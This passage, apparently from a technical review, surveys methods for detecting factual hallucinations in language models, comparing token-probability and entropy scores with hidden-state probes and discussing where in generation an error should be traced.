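The 10% to 40% share of confident hallucinations applies only to questions the model could reliably answer. Simhi and colleagues left out the others, including those where the model had learned something false. They also used short answers and prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so the rate in ordinary long-form writing could be quite different.

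Measured confidence also depends on the sampling settings. Using semantic entropy, *HACK* (2025) found that confident errors were even more common at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The lower temperature makes the samples more alike.

Semantic entropy misses an error if every sample repeats it, because the samples then form one group and the entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples for a question agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

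The problem is severe for popular misconceptions, which a model can pick up from its training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes that read hidden states.

Still, many errors are reflected in the probabilities. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the hallucinated outputs. Varga's birth year would be one of these cases, because "47" had a probability of 0.40.

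### Scores below chance in HELM

Some results on HELM, the benchmark of human-checked Wikipedia continuations, are more puzzling. Su and colleagues tested several probability scores on it, and most did much worse than guessing for the Llama 2 chat models. The lowest AUC was 0.27, for mean token probability on sentences by the 13-billion-parameter model.

The next table gives their sentence-level results for entropy, along with the share of true sentences, calculated from their counts. The last column is the correlation between each sentence's highest token entropy and the human labels. A positive correlation means this entropy was higher on average in false sentences.

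| Model | True sentences | AUC, mean entropy | AUC, highest entropy | Correlation, highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 70% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 68% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Falcon-40B | 50% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 50% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 45% | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

An AUC of 0.27 would mean that false sentences looked more certain than true ones in 73% of pairs, so a detector could do fairly well by reversing the scores. The reversal could be real. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy signal reversed on requests for citations, and the chat models may have written their false sentences in an especially predictable style. A long, formulaic sentence also has a low mean entropy even if it contains one wrong date. This would fit the smaller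 reversal when sentences are scored by their highest token entropy, but it wouldn't explain why only the chat models were affected.

However, methods that don't use Llama's token probabilities also had AUCs below 0.5. On the 13B chat model's sentences, a method that compares the wording of several responses had an AUC of 0.27, and GPT-4 had 0.41 when asked to judge the text directly. The low AUCs may therefore come from the sentences, the labels or the scoring.

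The correlations don't fit the AUCs well either. For the 13B chat model, false sentences had higher entropy on average, but the AUC of 0.44 implies that they ranked below true ones more often than not. GPT-J has a much weaker correlation but a much higher AUC. A few extreme values or an unusual definition of AUC could produce this mismatch.

Su and colleagues don't specify which curve their AUC refers to. Guessing gives 0.5 under the usual ROC curve, but under a precision–recall curve it gives the share of items that belong to the class being detected. The AUCs in the table roughly follow the share of true sentences. If they come from a precision–recall curve for detecting true sentences, guessing would give 0.70 for GPT-J and 0.45 for the 13B chat model, and the gap between the two models would be much less surprising.

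This wouldn't explain everything, since 0.34 is still well below 0.45. The AUCs are also higher for whole passages than for sentences, although completely true passages should be rarer than true sentences. A simple reversal of the scores can't be the whole explanation either, because it would have pushed OPT and GPT-J below 0.5 too. HELM's labels and hidden states are public, so other researchers could recompute the scores and state which curve they used. Without that check, the table is weak evidence that token probabilities are misleading in chat models.

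## Reading errors from hidden activations

A model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state using a fixed calculation. A probe learns a different calculation from examples of correct and incorrect text, and applies it to that hidden state or to one from an earlier layer. It can therefore catch some errors to which the model assigned a high probability, if their hidden states differ from those of true statements.

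### From ready-made statements to generated text

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier called SAPLMA to separate true statements from false ones, using a model's hidden states as it read statements from a ready-made set. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that several later studies also relied on constructed or altered statements and did not test whether models could assess claims they had written themselves.

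Su and colleagues tested SAPLMA on the human-checked, model-generated sentences in HELM. They compared it with their own classifier, MIND, trained on each model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the human labels.

| Model | AUC, SAPLMA | AUC, MIND | Correlation, SAPLMA | Correlation, MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
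| OPT-6.7B | 0.62 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Like the probability scores on HELM, the AUCs fall with the share of true sentences, so the correlations are probably a better guide. MIND's correlations are similar for all six models, and a correlation of 0.43 would usually go with an AUC of about 0.75, well above the 0.60 in the last row. SAPLMA's correlations are close to zero for most models. Su and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to training text that the model didn't write.

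MIND is a small four-layer neural network. Its only input is the language model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of the text. Checking a response took 0.05 seconds, about 3% of the time needed to generate it. The best competing method, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares several responses to the same prompt, had nearly the same AUC on GPT-J's sentences (0.87) but took 15 seconds.

Each training example for MIND has one label for a whole continuation, so the classifier never learns which word was wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues had already trained probes token by token in 2023 to detect text that a source document doesn't support. On two of their three tasks, they found that the probes marked the unsupported words at least as well as an expert human annotator. Obeso and colleagues later used token-level training to detect false statements in long answers written without a source.

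### Setting up the training

A researcher first has to choose which layer to read. CH-Wang and colleagues found that their probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4, so the choice mattered little for detecting errors against a source. Obeso and colleagues use a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In a study of short trivia answers described below, however, the best layer was 25% of the way through one 7-billion-parameter model and 85% through another. Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one would inflate the score, so researchers should choose the layer using separate data.

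The next step is to pair hidden states with labels. If an annotator marks "1952" as the wrong birth year for Elsa Varga, the states at "19" and "52" both become examples of wrong tokens. Obeso and colleagues pair the label for "52" with the state the model computes after taking "52" as input, so their probe detects an error the model has just written.

Probes that score a whole answer need a single vector, and many use the state at the last token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the last token of the first sentence works better because models often give the answer early. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that averaging all the states has a drawback in long text, where each new step changes the average less and less. Once a model has written 1,000 tokens, a 20-token step containing an error makes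 up only 2% of a plain average.

Most tokens are right, so a probe could get a low training loss by giving every token a low error score. Researchers counter this by giving wrong tokens more weight. One scheme weights each wrong token by the share of right tokens, and each right token by the share of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and each group has a total weight of 47.5. The weighting also raises the probe's scores. A token with a true 5% chance of being wrong would score about 0.5, so a user would have to correct the scores before reading them as probabilities.

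Obeso and colleagues instead give tokens inside labelled entities ten times the weight of other tokens, whether the entity is right or wrong. This keeps the many ordinary words between entities from dominating the training.

Finally, the probe needs a test on text it hasn't seen. Splitting a collection by token could put "19" in the training set and "52" from the same answer in the test set. Obeso and colleagues split by prompt instead and keep 1,000 prompts each from LongFact and LongFact++ for testing. Different prompts can still concern the same subject, so they also test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that they leave out of training entirely.

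### A loss for errors shorter than their labels

The label for "1952" covers two tokens, but only "52" is wrong. To see why this matters, suppose that the probe currently gives "19" a score of 0.2 and "52" a score of 0.73. The standard loss for one token is:

loss = −log p if the label is "wrong", and −log(1 − p) if it is "right"

This gives a loss of 1.61 for "19" and 0.31 for "52". Training reduces the larger loss first, so it would mostly raise the score of "19". But "19" is correct here, and it also begins most of the correct birth years in other biographies of the period. The probe would learn to give moderately high scores to whole dates rather than a very high score to the wrong digits.

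Obeso and colleagues add a second term, the span-max loss, which looks only at the highest score in each labelled entity:

probe loss = (1 − ω) × sum over all tokens of (weight × loss) + ω × sum over entities of loss(highest score)

For the wrong year, the highest score is 0.73, so the span-max loss is 0.31. Training can reduce it by raising the score of "52" alone. For an entity labelled as right, the same term pushes every score down. If the correct year "1968" had scores of 0.2 and 0.73, its loss would be 1.31. Training would lower the 0.73 first. If it fell below 0.2, the other token's score would become the highest, and training would start to lower that too.

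The span-max loss works badly at the start of training, when the scores are close to random. If "19" scored 0.51 and "52" scored 0.50, the loss would reinforce the wrong choice. Obeso and colleagues therefore raise ω gradually from 0 to 1. The probe learns from the first term roughly what wrong entities look like, and the second term then concentrates the signal on the most informative token.

When ω reaches 1, tokens outside the labelled entities no longer affect the loss. The main tests on long answers also score only labelled entities. The published AUCs therefore measure how well the probe separates wrong names and dates from right ones, but not how often it would flag the ordinary words around them. A user watching the scores during generation would see scores for those words too.

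### Adapters and what they change

A linear probe uses the hidden states as they are. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the model's weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter would need about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Training adjusts the adapters and the probe together, which changes the hidden states in ways that make errors easier to detect. Training took less than two hours on one H100 graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

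The adapters sit in the layers that also produce the text, so they can change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

They tried two penalties. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapters have moved the model's next-token probabilities:

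KL = sum over tokens of new probability × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

If the adapters changed the probabilities of "52", "47" and "49" from 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the KL divergence at that position would be 0.038.

The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's responses to the original's, so 50% means no loss of quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

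| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

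Obeso and colleagues used the setting in the third row by default in most of their experiments, and it clearly made the model's writing worse. The KL penalty avoided this and lowered AUC by only 0.004, and they recommend it for practical use.

Some lightly penalised adapters made models more cautious. When asked which singer-songwriter's name is an anagram of "O UGLY NINE" (Neil Young), the original 8B model answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", while the modified one answered that it couldn't find a match. Such examples are anecdotal and appeared only when the probe read the final layer.

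Adapters also make errors harder to trace. In the tests, the original model wrote the answers and the modified model processed them, so the probe read hidden states slightly different from the ones that produced the error. A linear probe that reads the original model's states avoids this problem.

### Results on long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with the highest perplexity and entropy in each entity. They also adapted semantic entropy to long text by cutting the answer just before an entity, sampling ten short continuations and grouping those with the same meaning. The table gives the AUC of each method.

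| Test | Model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
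| Trivia | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, both probes caught far more errors than the uncertainty measures did. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the 70B model's wrong entities and the adapter probe caught 72%, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and about 30% each for entropy and perplexity. The linear probe did equally well on HealthBench, so familiarity with the LongFact subjects can't explain its lead. All these scores depend on Claude's imperfect labels.

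The result doesn't require a large training set either. For Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, the team trained the probes on only 2,000 of each model's own long answers. On LongFact, the linear probes reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 and the adapter probes reached 0.87 to 0.89.

Entropy beat the linear probe on the 8B model's short trivia answers, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.92. It also detected 86% of the wrong answers at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 76% for the linear probe. The test left out questions that the model got right only some of the time, which probably helped entropy. A model that is right five times out of five at a temperature of 1 usually gives the right answer a high probability, so most of the correct answers left in the test had low entropy. The adapter probe still did better, with an AUC of 0.97.

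A mathematics solution has no entities to label, so its score is the highest that any of its tokens receives. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score, so if wrong solutions tend to be longer, part of the AUC could come from length alone.

Asking a model about its own text worked much worse than reading its internal states. Obeso and colleagues showed the two Llama models a sentence from their earlier response and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question improved the scores only slightly.

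Acting on a probe's scores can remove many correct answers, even when the probe has an AUC of 0.90. In another experiment, a system stopped Llama-3.3-70B and made it abstain whenever any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, the model gave about 450 fewer wrong answers, but its correct answers also fell from 212 to 96.

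### When output confidence does better

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about probes in *Detection Without Correction*. They had seven models answer 500 trivia questions and compared linear probes with a simple confidence score, the answer's probability adjusted for its length.

| Model | Parameters | AUC, probe | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
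| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters. The comparison was, if anything, biased towards the probes, because their AUCs are the best of five token positions at the best layer. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the largest gap is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 when calculated from the table.

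Roy and colleagues also conclude that models below 400 million parameters have no usable signal in their hidden states. The table doesn't support such a clear cutoff, since the probe for GPT-2 Small scored slightly higher than the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

At first sight, these results contradict those of Obeso and colleagues, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Obeso and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
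|---|---|---|
| Text | long answers, trivia, mathematics | trivia answers |
| Labels for trivia | a language model compares the answer with the known one | exact match with the known answer |
| Trivia questions | only those always right or always wrong | all 500 |
| Training data | about 25,000 answers for the two main models | about 400 answers at a time |
| States read | every token in the answer's entity | one of the first five positions |
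| Model size | 7 to 70 billion parameters | 117 million to 7 billion |

Several of these differences put the probes of Roy and colleagues at a disadvantage. Four hundred answers are few for learning a direction in states made up of thousands of numbers, even after the team compressed each state to between 97 and 184 numbers. The probes could also be limited by where they read the states, which is at the end of the question and at the first four tokens of the response. If a model begins with "The answer to this question is", none of these positions reaches the answer, whereas the confidence score covers the whole response.

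Exact matching can also count a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unusual. Such labeling errors probably lower the AUC of both methods, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The two studies roughly agree where they overlap most, on short trivia answers from a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both found that a simple measure of output uncertainty beat a linear probe. Roy and colleagues didn't test long text, where Obeso and colleagues' probes have their clearest lead. When Obeso and colleagues moved from trivia to LongFact, the AUC of entropy fell by 0.20 for the 8B model and 0.13 for the 70B model, while the linear probe's fell by only 0.06 and 0.08. A likely reason is that long text has many true continuations, which raises entropy without raising the chance of an error.

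Roy and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that output confidence is the better tool at every scale above 410 million parameters. Their evidence covers only short answers, small training sets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so a fairly simple experiment could settle more of the question. Researchers could score the same short and long Qwen answers with both methods, using the same labels and varying the number of training examples.

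The probes' one advantage in the trivia study is that they can give a score before the model writes anything. In a separate causal test, Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by changing the hidden states along the probe's direction, but this failed in all seven models.

A more powerful classifier seems to improve detection only slightly. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network raised the AUC by about 1% in the trivia study. Su and colleagues gained about one percentage point in accuracy by increasing MIND's classifier from two layers to four. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger gains on Qwen2.5-7B, with most AUCs rising by 0.05 or more, but its results table has identical figures in two columns for different measures, so these gains need checking.

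### Scoring whole claims

Han and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) used hidden states to score factual claims instead of entities. According to *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), their probes give each claim a single factuality score. A claim can include a relation between two names, so this kind of probe could in principle flag "Varga taught Pál Kende" when Kende taught Varga. An entity probe might miss that error.

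Probes that score whole claims can't assign the score to particular tokens. A score of 0.9 for "Elsa Varga was born in Szeged in 1952" doesn't show whether the place or the year is wrong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* leaves these probes out of its token-level comparison for this reason. A user can rely on them to find which claim to check, but they do little to help a researcher find the hidden state behind the error.

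Evidence also suggests that some internal signals fail to identify false claims. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a pilot test on Llama-3-8B's answers to 200 LongFact prompts. The answers contained 2,394 true claims and 223 false ones. On a sample of 223 true and 223 false claims, neither of the two internal signals tested predicted errors better than guessing.

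This evidence against probes is weaker than it may seem, because the paper's "internal states" include output probabilities. These need no training, and Fadeeva and colleagues also found them weak for judging whole claims. Unlike a raw probability, a trained probe can learn to ignore uncertainty about wording and about what to say next.

### Token-level detectors in 2026

Newer detectors also score individual tokens. Some read the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, while others need only the text. Only the first kind can provide direct evidence about what happened inside that model.

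*External Observers May See More Clearly*, published in October 2026, uses hidden states from the open models SmolLM2, TinyLlama and Mistral-7B. It gives separate labels to the first token of an error, the later tokens of the same error, and all other tokens. In Varga's sentence, "19" would get the first label and "52" the second. The study compares a probe that scores each token on its own with networks that read the whole sequence of states, to test whether the surrounding tokens help locate an error.

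*Token-Guard* (2026) uses a language model's hidden states to influence the text as the model generates it. At each step, it scores several candidate tokens, partly using the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. It combines candidates that pass a threshold into longer segments, then scores those segments. It keeps only a running average of the earlier states, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

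Detectors that use only text can be surprisingly accurate. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* scores each token with 33 features, including whether the word appears in the source document, whether the source contradicts the sentence, and how low a probability the token gets from TinyLlama, which didn't write the text. On RAGTruth, where 5.6% of tokens are wrong, a network that processes the tokens' features in sequence had an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.765 for a network of similar size that processes one token at a time.

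Reading tokens as a sequence helps the detector because wrong tokens come in runs. In RAGTruth, a token is wrong 90.2% of the time after a wrong token, but only 0.6% of the time after a right one. When the detector flags one token with high confidence, it can therefore raise the scores of neighbouring tokens. Part of this pattern comes from the annotators, who mark whole phrases. If they had marked only the words that had to change, the runs would be shorter and the advantage probably smaller. The detector also processes text in both directions, so it can't score a token until the words after it are available.

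The method would be hard to apply to a biography written without a source, because many of its 20 text features measure overlap with the source document. Those 20 features alone gave an AUC of 0.832, and adding all the other signals raised it by only 0.013.

The same study also shows that a detector's score can improve without better information about the model. Lookback Lens, an earlier method, applies a linear classifier to attention values. It had an AUC of 0.73 when the study tested it on answers from RAGTruth's open models, and feeding the same values to the sequence network raised the AUC to 0.838. In both tests, the attention values came from Qwen3-14B, which hadn't written the answers. A detector described as using a model's activations may therefore have had no access to the model that wrote the answers.

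In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to detect errors in mathematical solutions by scoring every token. The solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, a closed model whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Four other language models marked the errors in the training data, and GPT-5 and o3 marked those in the test data. The weighting by shares described earlier comes from this study and improved detection on all four mathematical benchmarks.

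On wrong solutions to a standard set of 500 problems, the smallest detector scored a token-level F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.10 for the same Qwen model before training. The much larger QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before marking errors, scored 0.55. On correct solutions, the smallest detector left 94.8% of tokens unflagged, compared with 98.7% for the 8-billion-parameter detector.

The hidden states in these detectors belong to the model that reads the text, not the model that wrote it. They may be enough in mathematics, where a reader can recognise a faulty calculation from the text. But a false birth year looks as plausible as the true one, so a detector that reads only the text needs to have learned the right year, have access to a source, or detect patterns in how models write when they are wrong.

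## Which moment of the writing the error should be traced to

Suppose a model writing Elsa Varga's biography has reached the words "She won the 1987 prize for". Varga did win a prize that year, for the book *Ferns of the Mecsek*, but the model continues with "Mosses of the Mecsek", a book that doesn't exist. The first false word is "Mosses", but the error may have started when the model wrote "She won the 1987 prize for", because the sentence then needs a title whether or not the model has learned the right one.

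A researcher who wants to link this error to a hidden state has at least four moments to choose from:

| Moment | In the example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply begins | the end of the user's request | The hidden state there predicts the error, even among questions on the same topic |
| When the sentence commits to a fact | "She won the 1987 prize for" | Few continuations contain the error before these words, and many do after them |
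| At the first wrong token | "Mosses" | Many continuations from "for" are right, but almost none from "Mosses" are |
| After the error is on the page | a later sentence about her years of collecting moss | The model makes the later mistake only if the earlier one is in its text |

More than one of these can apply to the same error. The choice between "for" and "Mosses" matters, even though the words are adjacent, because the hidden state at "Mosses" already has the wrong word as its input. A signal there may be a result of the error rather than its source.

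### Before the reply begins

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict errors from the query alone. They gave Llama 2 7B queries from over 700 datasets, covering 15 kinds of task, and trained a small neural network on the hidden state at each query's last token. The network predicted whether the reply would be a hallucination with an average accuracy of 84.3%. Accuracy varied by task, from 74.2% on dialogue and 76.9% on translation to 96.0% on converting numbers. Asking the model in advance whether it could answer accurately worked much worse, because the output was almost always "yes".

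Three automatic measures, which mostly compare the reply with a reference answer, determined the labels. A reply counted as a hallucination only if it scored badly on all three, and as sound only if it scored well on all three. This rule seems to leave out borderline replies, which makes the task easier. A "hallucination" here is a reply that matches the reference answer poorly, and such a reply isn't always false.

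A probe could predict these errors either because the hidden state reflects that the model lacks a particular fact or because the probe detects the kinds of query that models usually get wrong. Some results by Ji and colleagues suggest that much of the signal is of the second kind. When they used Mistral 7B's hidden states to predict Llama 2's errors, accuracy fell by only about 1.5 to 4 percentage points on the four tasks they tried. And a probe trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

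Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways to predict errors without detecting ignorance. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can score well just by recognising history questions. It can also recognise questions with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time. They propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting that from the detector's score, and they conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question. The subtraction may penalise detectors slightly too much, because a classifier that has learned that a model is bad at history has learned something true about that model, though nothing about the particular fact.

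Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made a more direct comparison. For each of six models, they trained a linear probe on the state at the end of a trivia question, and a separate classifier on the question's text alone. On further trivia questions, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. On new questions about the birth years of notable people, the probe did better for all six, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.83, against 0.58 to 0.72 for the text classifier. Neither method did much better than guessing on mathematical word problems.

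How famous each person is might explain the probe's lead on the birth-year questions. The questions all have the same form, so question type can't explain it. The birth years of Darwin and Einstein were among the correct answers that Mistral's probe scored highest. A probe that picks up how well known a person is would do well on such a set without detecting whether the model has learned that person's birth year. A stricter test would use equally obscure people and compare those whose birth years the model gets right with those it gets wrong.

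The closest results to such a test are mixed. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used a probe to predict how often a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would hallucinate on each of 61 prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.78 across all prompts, but within categories it was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for prompts with a false premise, and 0.45 for factual prompts. With only 14 to 22 prompts per category, none of the within-category correlations was statistically significant, but the probe had mostly learned to tell the categories apart.

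In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found more specific information in mathematics and coding. On about 4,000 competition problems, they trained some probes to predict how hard students find each problem and others to predict how often the model solves it. The hidden states predicted difficulty for students more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. But the probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did, so the hidden states contain information beyond general difficulty.

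That signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer before answering. For GPT-OSS-20B, its correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, plausibly because more of what decides the outcome then happens after the prompt. Even in ordinary short answers, the state before the reply is not always the most informative. Roy and colleagues found it significantly more informative than the state four tokens later in two of seven models, and in only one after correcting for multiple tests.

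The hidden state before the reply also can't explain why one run goes wrong and another doesn't, because both start from the same state. In Akarlar's experiment, 27 of the 61 prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated replies in 20 runs. For prompts like these, the hidden state before the reply can at best predict the error rate.

### The first wrong token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, asked whether all the tokens in an erroneous span are equally easy to detect. They used RAGTruth replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), in which people had marked text that a supplied document doesn't support. They ran each reply through the model that wrote it to recover the token scores, then grouped the tokens of nearly 6,900 marked spans by their position in the span. The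 median span was six to eight tokens long.

Entropy separated the first token of a marked span from unmarked tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in the same span, the AUC was barely above 0.5, whichever score Snel and Oh used. The AUC for first tokens varied widely between replies, so high entropy isn't a reliable sign of an error in any particular reply.

Later tokens get high probabilities because they follow from what the model has already written. Suppose that after "She won the 1987 prize for", the model gives "Mosses" a probability of 0.40, "Ferns" 0.25, "Flora" 0.20 and "Plants" 0.15, for an entropy of 1.32 nats. Once it has drawn "Mosses", it might give "of" a probability of 0.95 and "and" 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.20 nats. The high probability of "of" doesn't show whether a book about mosses exists.

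Annotation adds to the effect, because annotators who mark a whole title also mark predictable words such as "of" and "the". An AUC near 0.5 for later tokens therefore doesn't mean that their hidden states are uninformative. Snel and Oh tested only scores calculated from the output, and they suggest testing hidden states next.

The comparison may also exaggerate how distinctive the first token is. Unmarked text includes every "the" and "was", while an erroneous span often starts at a name or number, where many words could come next. A better comparison would be with the first tokens of correct names and numbers. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, has the same weakness. Entropy jumped by 0.245 on average where an error began and dropped sharply one token later. In correct answers the average change was 0.012, but the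 researchers measured it at random positions, most of which wouldn't be the start of a new claim.

The difference in entropy between wrong and right text is smaller when the texts compared are more alike. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that wrong tokens had 0.295 more entropy than right ones when different models had written the two texts, but only 0.090 more when the same model had written both. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* looked at 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy peaked where the answer began in both correct and hallucinated replies. It was higher on average in the hallucinated ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

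Those 500 answers had no source document, unlike the replies in RAGTruth. A model that summarises a document can copy much of its wording, which tends to keep entropy low, and an unsupported statement may begin just where the copying stops. A model writing a biography from memory has no document to copy, so the RAGTruth result may not carry over to errors about the world.

A wrong answer can also begin with correct tokens. Among the errors in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* where the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2, about 80% began correctly and went wrong later. For example, when the answer was Adam Smith, a model might write "Adam Levine", where the first wrong token is "Levine". A researcher who always reads the model's state at the first token of a name will therefore often read a state from before the mistake, though a shared first name is only weak evidence that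 the model was close to the right answer.

The start of the error also matters for a tool that warns users. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that if a monitor raises the alarm ten tokens late, the false claim has already reached the reader. It therefore measures how many tokens pass after the error starts before a detector reacts, which an AUC over all tokens doesn't show.

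### After the error is on the page

An early mistake can lead to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Over 95% of replies began with "Yes" or "No". That first token was often a guess, because the computation for a single token isn't enough to work out whether a large number is prime.

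When the model gave a wrong answer, it went on to explain it. For example, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the team asked the same model in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. The table shows how often the answers were wrong, and how often the model rejected its own false explanation when asked about it separately.

| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, explanation rejected | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, explanation rejected |
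|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT's rejections on senators, but its own count, 98 of 153, comes to 64%.

Zhang and colleagues trace a false factor in the model's explanation to the "No" at the start of the reply, which the explanation then has to fit. If the model rejects the same factor elsewhere, the error probably doesn't come from a gap in its knowledge about that factor. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, which supports their account. However, it also gave the models more computation before they answered, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the early "No".

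The rejection rates should also be read with some caution, because all the numbers in the prime test are prime, so "no" is always the right answer to a question about a proposed factor. A model that tends to say no would appear to know that its explanation was wrong. Including some true claims would show how much this tendency affects the rates.

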